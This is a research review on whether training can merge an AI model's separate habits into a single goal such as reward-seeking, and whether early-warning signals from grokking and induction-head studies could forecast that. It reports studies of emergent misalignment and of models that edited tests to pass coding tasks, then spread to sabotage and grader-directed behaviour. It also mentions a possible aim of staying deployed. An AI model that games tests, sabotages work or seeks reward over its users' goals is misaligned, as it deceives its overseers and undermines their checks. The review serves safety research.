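Selection might also favour an aim that works in every environment over habits that each work in only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

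An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests how this could happen. In each environment, a model either reasons about reward or uses a local skill. It gets better at whichever it practises, and some of that improvement carries over to other environments. In a single environment, the model can come to rely on reasoning about reward if that starts out more effective or improves faster. With many environments, the carry-over matters more.

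For example, suppose developers can afford 100 rounds of training, divided equally among the environments. Each round improves a strategy by 1 unit in the environment where it takes place. It also improves the strategy in every other environment, by 0.3 units for reward-seeking and 0.02 for a local skill. If the model spent all its rounds on one strategy, it would gain this much in each environment:

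| Environments | Reward-seeking | Local skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 37 | 12 |
| 100 | 31 | 3 |

Both strategies improve more slowly when training is spread thin, but the slowdown is far greater for the local skill. This supports the third premise of the argument for consolidation, that training favours a single objective, and gives it a basis other than simplicity. This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning about reward carries over better than a local skill, which nobody has measured in a large model.

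The simulations in *Physics of RL* also contain a transition, between training runs where reward-seeking wins and runs where it doesn't. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. This doesn't imply a sudden change within any one run, and the post lists the shape of that curve among the things for experiments to check. A commenter adds that the model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. If seeking reward still requires the local skill in every environment, improving the local skill directly might work better.

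Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar case for a single goal, because training reinforces a widely useful pattern of thought in more situations. It is more sceptical about a model that seeks reward only to serve a hidden long-term aim, because the extra reasoning this requires may atrophy if the model never uses it in training. If so, broad reward-seeking could consolidate while the more dangerous long-term aim fades.

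### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The best evidence of abruptness comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned in one field, on questions outside that field, collecting 1,344 answers from each. The models trained on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. These scores are for finished models, so they don't show how quickly the misbehaviour arrived.

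In their 2025 paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to a tiny add-on that could push the model's internal activity in only one direction. That direction turned sharply during a short stretch of training. A rapid change in behaviour accompanied the turn and was clearest when the team amplified the add-on. Scoring that counts only answers past some threshold might exaggerate the change in behaviour, but this objection doesn't apply to the turn inside the network.

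Arnold and Lörch, also in 2025, compared the distribution of a model's answers at different points in fine-tuning and measured how much of the change concerned alignment and how much concerned other things, such as wordiness. The behavioural transition came after the peak in the size of the gradient, so some internal change came first. This is a modest form of hidden progress, but neither study shows a long delay between internal change and the change in behaviour.

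These two studies come closest to the premise that something takes over quickly and affects many contexts at once. But the change needed very little new structure, since one direction was enough to produce it. A model trained on human writing can already imitate careless or malicious people, and the fine-tuning may only have made one such character the default. If so, most of the components already existed, and Lawrence Chan's lesson from grokking would lead us to expect a quick change.

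It is also unclear whether the result is a goal. A model that gives harmful advice about medicine, money and sport has a broad disposition. To show that it has a goal, researchers would need to identify one that the harmful advice serves, then test whether the model gives good advice when good advice would serve that goal better.

Misbehaviour can also spread during reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks became misaligned in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that misalignment clearly increased when cheating began, with no such increase in runs that never learned to cheat. When training prompts presented cheating as consistent with good behaviour, models that cheated scored about as well on alignment as those that never learned to cheat.

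Here, broader misalignment appeared at about the same time as cheating, which developers could see. If cheating increases suddenly because a model finds a trick that works, misalignment may increase suddenly for the same reason. The effect of the prompts suggests that the spread from cheating to broader misalignment depends on how the model interprets cheating, which would be hard to explain if cheating simply strengthened one habit.

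Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking spreads in a similar way. They studied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one set of short programming problems, they measured how much a model's beliefs about the grader changed its choice between two ways of building a list. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift was 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had acquired something broader than a habit of editing them. The speed of the change is unknown because the researchers compared only versions from before and after the training.

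### When an agent starts to plan

Orthonormal's argument was about a planner that forms unnoticed. Bush and colleagues (2025) traced the formation of a planner in an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent was not explicitly designed to plan, but the team could read its intended moves from its internal activity, and altering those plans changed what it did.

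They also went back through training and found that the plans appeared when the agent began to benefit from extra time to think before moving. The planner was therefore useful about as soon as researchers could detect it, and a test of behaviour would have revealed it. This makes it more plausible that gradient descent can build a planner in stages, each of which helps, and less plausible that a planner would form without affecting behaviour, at least for a task where planning brings an immediate advantage. The study has less bearing on goals, because every level of Sokoban has the same objective and the agent had no separate habits to merge.

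### Do dispositions stay narrow?

Much of the evidence on alignment training suggests that new dispositions often fail to spread. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is typical, a network can finish training with many context-bound dispositions, as the first premise requires, and never consolidate them.

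Other training has carried over much better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results on separate audits. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. Results improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

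The contrast suggests that how broadly a disposition generalizes depends on what the training teaches. A model that learns reasons for acting well may apply them widely from the start, without first learning separate good habits and then merging them. These comparisons can't show whether that happened, because they only cover results after training.

Good results across many tests can also come from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that decided to side with users over the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

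### Does any study show the full pattern?

None of these studies shows the full grokking pattern for a goal. The table compares those that bear on timing.

| Study | Points in training | What changed | Delay | Abruptness | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Four checkpoints, two for honesty | Reward-seeking, mostly in coding | Not measured | Looks gradual | Some |
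| Soubki and colleagues | Every five updates | One disposition | Not measured | Not established | Not tested |
| Turner and colleagues; Arnold and Lörch | Throughout fine-tuning | A broad disposition | Not shown | Yes | Brief |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Around the onset of cheating | A broad disposition | Not shown | Unclear | Not shown |
| Bush and colleagues | Throughout training | Planning in one game | Not shown | Unclear | Little sign of it |

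Of these cases, o3 has the most goal-like aim, and its change looks the most gradual. The fastest changes are in emergent misalignment, which produces a broad disposition that may serve no aim. To find a real counterpart to grokking, researchers would need to start with a model that already earned high reward through separate habits, keep training it on the same tasks, and find that a single aim had taken over those habits long after reward was already high.

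The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. With checkpoints as far apart as those from o3, a sudden change could look like part of a slow trend. Most of these studies also detected dispositions through their effects on a model's behaviour, so they would miss a change that affected neither reward nor familiar behaviour.

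## Can grokking, or goal consolidation, be predicted before it happens?

Researchers can measure hidden progress while performance is flat, but a quantity that changes before the network generalises doesn't by itself forecast when it will. Suppose a network generalises at step 10,000. Researchers who study its checkpoints a month later can explain the change, and a monitor that goes off at step 9,950, when held-out accuracy has started to climb, detects it. A forecast would have to come earlier, perhaps at step 8,000, and give a time, such as "between steps 9,500 and 10,500".

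Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced progress measures in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), which studied networks learning parities. In a typical parity task, a network is given a row of 50 switches and has to determine whether an odd number of three particular switches are on, without being told which three. Knowing two of them doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third. Accuracy can therefore stay at chance while the network is partway to a solution. According to Nanda and colleagues, Barak and colleagues proved that training amplifies a particular mechanism and proposed a measure that improves smoothly before the network's performance does.

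Nanda and colleagues derived restricted and excluded loss from a fully trained network, so these measures can explain grokking only after it has happened. They wrote that they lacked "a general notion of criticality" that would predict when grokking occurs.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A forecaster sees the log of a training run up to the present and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. A false alarm is one raised in a run where the event never happens, so a fair test needs some runs without the event. Otherwise, a forecaster that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run would score best, since it would never miss an event and would have the longest possible lead time.

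### What the early signals measure

The earliest of these attempts, *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens* (Notsawo et al., 2023), used oscillations in the loss curve early in training to predict whether a network would grok. This helps in deciding which runs to continue, but it doesn't predict when grokking will happen.

Several papers from 2026 look for other signals. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the loss surface curves. The method updates the weights on one small batch of training examples and then on another, and repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order. On a surface without curvature, both orders lead to the same weights. The measure is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the two update sizes. It counts as a warning of grokking when it exceeds both 20 and ten times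 its initial value.

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, borrows a method from the study of earthquakes. The method places the entries of the gradient on a random graph and lets the largest tenth of them pass part of their value to their neighbours, which may then do the same. The size of the largest avalanche grows with the number of weights *N* roughly as *N*^*D*, where *D* is the gradient dimension. On addition modulo 59, *D* was about 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, so doubling the number of weights made the largest avalanche about 2.2 times as big before grokking and 1.9 times as big afterwards.

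Two other measures use the activity in the network's second-to-last layer. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) groups held-out examples by their correct answer, then divides the average squared distance between the group centres by the average squared distance of examples from their own group's centre. The ratio rises when examples with the same answer draw together or when groups move apart. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

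Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly the activity spreads over its possible directions. If direction *k* accounts for a share *p* of the variation, the spectral entropy is:

−Σ *p* log *p* / log *d*

The sum runs over all *d* directions. With four directions, equal shares of 25% give an entropy of 1, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give about 0.42. Falling entropy means the network is concentrating its activity in fewer directions.

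*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) fits a set of clusters to a network's internal activity and tracks when a single cluster becomes unstable and starts to split. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers.

| Signal | Lead time before grokking | Result on runs that never grok |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature (Xu) | 17 to 98% of the time to grokking | Number of alarms not reported |
| Gradient dimension (Wang) | 100 to 200 epochs | Stayed above 1 |
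| Class separation (Golwala) | 950 ± 250 steps in the main test | Not tested |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | 1,020 steps on average | Fell anyway in the one network tested |
| Splitting clusters (Yang) | About 1,200 to 38,000 steps | Appeared in all three |

### Do these signals say when, or whether?

A long lead time can be of little use if it varies too much. Xu trained three networks at the same learning rate to track how deeply brackets were nested. The alarm came at step 1,000 in the network that grokked at step 44,000, at step 9,000 in the one that grokked at 32,000, and at step 13,500 in the one that grokked at 29,000. The earliest alarm came in the slowest run, and an engineer who saw an alarm would not have known whether grokking was 15,500 or 43,000 steps away.

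Xu also fits a formula for the lead time on a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions:

lead time = 0.149 × *t*^1.18

Here *t* is the step at which the network groks, which is what a forecaster wants to predict. The formula also fails for the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000. It gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began. The actual lead time was 112,000 steps.

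Class separation is more consistent. Its alarm came before grokking in all eight runs of Golwala's main test, on multiplication modulo 97. But it gives advance warning only when grokking is delayed. When the training set held 40% of the multiplication table instead of 30%, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and at 50% they came at the same time. In a separate test, Golwala stopped five runs 200 steps after the alarm. Their held-out accuracy ranged from 7% to 99%, so the alarm did not show how far grokking had progressed.

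Truong and colleagues use spectral entropy to forecast when a network will grok. They estimate the remaining steps as 245,000 × (*H* − 0.609)^1.65, where *H* is the current entropy and 0.609 is its average value when their networks grokked. At an entropy of 0.70, this gives about 4,700 steps. The 95% interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking might be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away.

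The paper's headline error of 4.1% is much lower, but it applies to predictions made one step before grokking. For a network that groks at step 14,360, the average in the main experiment, a 4.1% error is almost 600 steps. The entropy threshold also varies. At least one network generalised with its entropy at 0.654, and networks that learned to combine permutations had a higher average threshold of 0.655. An engineer would therefore need to complete some runs on a new task before forecasting others.

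Predicting whether a network will grok at all is even harder. Truong and colleagues trained a simpler network without attention on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but after 80,000 steps it still got almost no new sums right. They conclude that falling entropy is necessary for grokking in their setting but not sufficient.

Xu reports "no false positives" among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. The false-alarm rate is the share of controls that set off the alarm. In earlier experiments on arithmetic, curvature in the control runs grew 30 to 50 times, well past the tenfold growth the alarm requires. The alarm also requires curvature to exceed a fixed minimum, which those runs may not have reached, but growth that large is a good reason to check whether they set it off.

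At epoch 100, Wang found a gradient dimension of about 1.02 for runs that grokked and 1.75 for runs that didn't. But each value comes from a fit across networks of different sizes, so a single run has no gradient dimension. The crossing at 1 appears only after Wang lines up the runs by when each one grokked, and it disappears when the values are plotted against ordinary training time. This is a promising way to study grokking, but in its current form nobody could use it to monitor a single run.

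The cluster signal that Yang proposes appeared within 60 steps in all 15 runs on modular addition, including three without weight decay that never grokked, so it can't distinguish runs that will grok from runs that won't. Yang combines it with the strength of weight decay, which predicts the timing well. Across 18 runs, halving weight decay multiplied the time to grok by about 2.3. But engineers choose the weight decay before training starts, so the forecast comes almost entirely from earlier runs with the same set-up.

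### Forecasting grokking under stricter rules

Howe tested forecasters on 466 grokking runs of transformers on modular arithmetic and simpler networks on the MNIST digits. Some runs included interventions that changed the time of generalisation by up to a factor of 100 and broke the usual link between the parameter norm and grokking. Howe chose each alarm's threshold on training runs only and allowed the alarm to go off in at most 5% of the runs that never grokked.

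Forecasting worked well in familiar conditions. A forecaster that combined several measurements had a median lead time of 10,400 steps on new random starts, about 60% of the delay. Howe then registered predictions before running further tests, in which the median lead time was 18,000 steps.

Howe developed forecasters of grokking on ordinary training runs and tested them on runs with interventions. In those tests, the median lead time of the parameter norm fell to zero. The combined forecaster also failed. It had avoided false alarms partly by learning what the norm usually looks like before grokking, and the interventions changed that. A simpler probe of the network's internal features still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. A forecaster that works well on past runs could therefore fail when developers change their training method, which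 is when they would most want a warning.

Knowing the mechanism improved prediction. Howe combined the internal probe with a range of parameter norms in which earlier work suggested that networks could generalise. The combined method still gave a median lead time of 12,400 steps under the changed training and missed no events. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work on MNIST, nor did thresholds fitted to MNIST work on arithmetic.

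The arithmetic runs also included networks that had built the structure of the general solution but never generalised. No forecaster could meet the 5% limit on these networks, which showed more apparent progress than the runs that did grok had shown before they changed. Another probe, which needed no labels, first seemed to give a lead time of 34,200 steps. But it raised false alarms in a confirmation test, and was mostly detecting Howe's interventions rather than signs that generalisation was approaching. A study that tested only runs that grokked would not have revealed either problem.

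### Forecasting induction heads

Induction heads are easier to predict because they have a known precursor, an earlier head that records which token came before each position. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starts on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. The goal was to predict when repetition would lower the model's loss by at least 2 at two measurements in a row. A drop of 2 makes the right token roughly seven times as likely.

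The alarm went off when the precursor's score reached 0.10. The event followed in all 30 runs, with a median lead time of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events (rank correlation 0.977). Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, choosing the best threshold with hindsight. Its rank correlation was the same, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it was detecting a change already in progress. Early improvements in copying did not help predict when the event would happen (correlation −0.03).

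Howe used half of the runs to set a window 300 steps wide, and all 15 events in the other half fell inside it. The events in the full set were spread over 1,750 steps, so the alarm removed most of the uncertainty about timing, which was small to begin with. Howe then tested the rule unchanged on new runs. The window caught 10 out of 10 events with wider models and less repetition, and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

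To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not form induction heads. Some were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and others had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe had expected the precursor to form even without repetition, but in that language the next token could be predicted from the current one alone, so recording the previous one had no use.

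Howe therefore designed a trap language, in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made the precursor useful on its own. In 10 runs where induction heads could not form, the precursor still formed and set off the alarm every time, as early as step 650.

Requiring some early improvement in copying as a second sign fixed this, with no false alarms in either language. Copying alone also gave premature alarms in 2 of the 10 runs where induction heads formed. With both signs, the order of the alarms in the trap language matched the order of the events exactly across 10 runs, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Early behaviour had been useless for timing by itself, but it helped to show whether the precursor was leading to induction.

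### A window that grows with training time

A fixed lead time of 975 steps can't hold in general. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event grew by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size increased it by 2.35. But the alarm still came at a similar fraction of the way to the event. Across 80 runs, the median was 84.3%, which gives this rule:

event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

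To allow for variation, Howe used a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000:

- The earliest expected time is 1.11 × 5,000 = 5,550.
- The central estimate is 1.19 × 5,000 = 5,950.
- The latest expected time is 1.36 × 5,000 = 6,800.

This window is 1,250 steps wide, about four times the width for the original settings, and it doubles if the alarm comes at step 10,000. Howe derived the rule from completed runs, then tested it on five new ones with a learning rate the rule had not covered. All five events fell in the window. The reason the fraction is about 84% is unknown, and the fraction may differ for other capabilities or architectures.

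The repaired alarm never went off in 33 runs where induction could not form, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate were 9%, the chance of 33 runs in a row without a false alarm would be 0.91^33, or about 4%. This limit applies only to runs like those Howe tested. The simple alarm also had no false alarms until it was tested on the trap language.

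In the three families of public language models that Howe examined, the precursor appeared before the ability to copy, but the results do not support the forecasts. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, after a billion training tokens, had the precursor but could not copy. The next checkpoint Howe lists that could copy came after 21 billion tokens, so the lead time could have been almost anything up to 20 billion tokens. All five Pythia models changed at about the same point, as expected of models trained with the same settings. One run per model is not enough to test whether an alarm predicts differences between runs.

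### What a forecast of a goal would need

Howe could forecast induction heads because researchers already knew their parts. Nobody has identified a precursor for goal consolidation. If an assistant's habits merge into an aim of getting high scores, two candidate precursors are a planner and a representation of the grader. An assistant would presumably need both to pursue high scores in unfamiliar settings. But like the precursor in the trap language, both could also form because they help with ordinary tasks. For example, a representation of the grader might help the assistant write what each grader wants without changing the assistant's ultimate goal.

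Persona vectors are the closest existing thing to a warning system for dispositions. Barez and colleagues describe them as directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can find these vectors automatically from a description of the trait. When fine-tuning changes a model's personality, the change correlates strongly with movement along the relevant vector. Researchers can also compare training data with the vector before fine-tuning and flag examples likely to induce the trait. This is a kind of forecast, but it only covers traits that someone has already named. If activity rose along the vectors for flattery, finishing tasks and passing tests, that would not show that the three had come to serve one goal.

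A forecast also needs an agreed definition of the event it predicts. The measure of reward-seeking used on o3 is a reasonable starting point because it quantifies how much beliefs about the grader change behaviour. Researchers might count the assistant's aim as consolidated when those beliefs shift its behaviour by at least 50 percentage points in conversation, office work and programming at two consecutive checkpoints, but they would have to fix the threshold in advance. Howe twice defined an event as reaching half of a run's own maximum, and both times an outlier made the definition fail.

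Such a rule would cover only one possible aim, so it might miss an assistant that consolidated around staying deployed. If the aim spread gradually, the forecast date would also be somewhat arbitrary, since moving the threshold from 50 points to 60 could change it by weeks. Each measurement would take a lot of compute, because the method trains new copies of every checkpoint.

The comparison runs are probably the hardest part to get. Howe could block induction by removing repetition or a layer, and then confirm that the model didn't copy. No one knows what to remove from an assistant's training to stop its habits from merging while leaving its abilities intact. Training three assistants, each in one setting, would prevent the habits from merging, but they would differ from the original in many other ways. A good comparison would be an assistant that plans well, understands its graders and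 still has three separate aims. To confirm that no single goal had formed, researchers would need the same measure of goals that the forecast depends on.

Developers would also need many of these runs. Lowering the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from 9% to 1% would take about 300 runs without a false alarm. A low rate matters because consolidation may be rare. If it happens in one training run out of 100, an alarm that catches every case but also goes off in 9% of the other runs would produce about nine false alarms for each true one. Companies that train the largest models usually have one run of each, as Howe notes, so they would have to calibrate the alarm on smaller models and hope it transferred.

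### Telling a goal from competence

Most of the signals that precede grokking track the formation of structure that makes a network better at its task. A network getting better at planning would produce similar signals whether its plans served one aim or three. The look-alikes in Howe's arithmetic runs show that this similarity can make every available forecaster fail, even on a task researchers understand completely.

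The repair that worked in the trap language, combining an internal precursor with early signs of the new behaviour, may not be available either. If a single aim takes over while the assistant acts as before in familiar settings, there may be no early behaviour to detect, so the second sign would also have to come from inside the network. One possibility is to repeat the editing test at successive checkpoints and see whether removing score-seeking in programming increasingly reduces flattery too. Growing dependence between these habits would be better evidence of consolidation than growing skill.

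Behavioural tests before the transition show only what the assistant does at that checkpoint. Even if testers correctly found three separate habits in thousands of unfamiliar situations, a single aim could come to control its behaviour a week later, a year later or never. A trend across several checkpoints might give some warning if the aim spread gradually, but if consolidation resembled grokking, the trend would be flat until shortly before the change.

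### Would a warning come in time?

If Howe's rule held for goals, an alarm on day 50 of training would come 5 to 18 days before the goal consolidated. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for goals, and developers would probably change the data or the reward in the meantime. Howe recommends recalibrating the alarm after any change that could alter the pace of training.

Developers would then have to act on the warning. Barez and colleagues outline a loop in which developers set acceptable limits for a quantity in advance, monitor it at each checkpoint, intervene if the model exceeds the limits, and then test the model again. Developers could intervene by changing the training data or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system does all of this at scale.

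In a very small experiment, Golwala showed that an alarm can come early enough to change the outcome. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth when the alarm went off kept two of three networks from grokking within 20,000 steps. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average, but all three of those networks eventually grokked. Developers who intervened against an unwanted goal would likewise not know whether they had prevented it or only delayed it.
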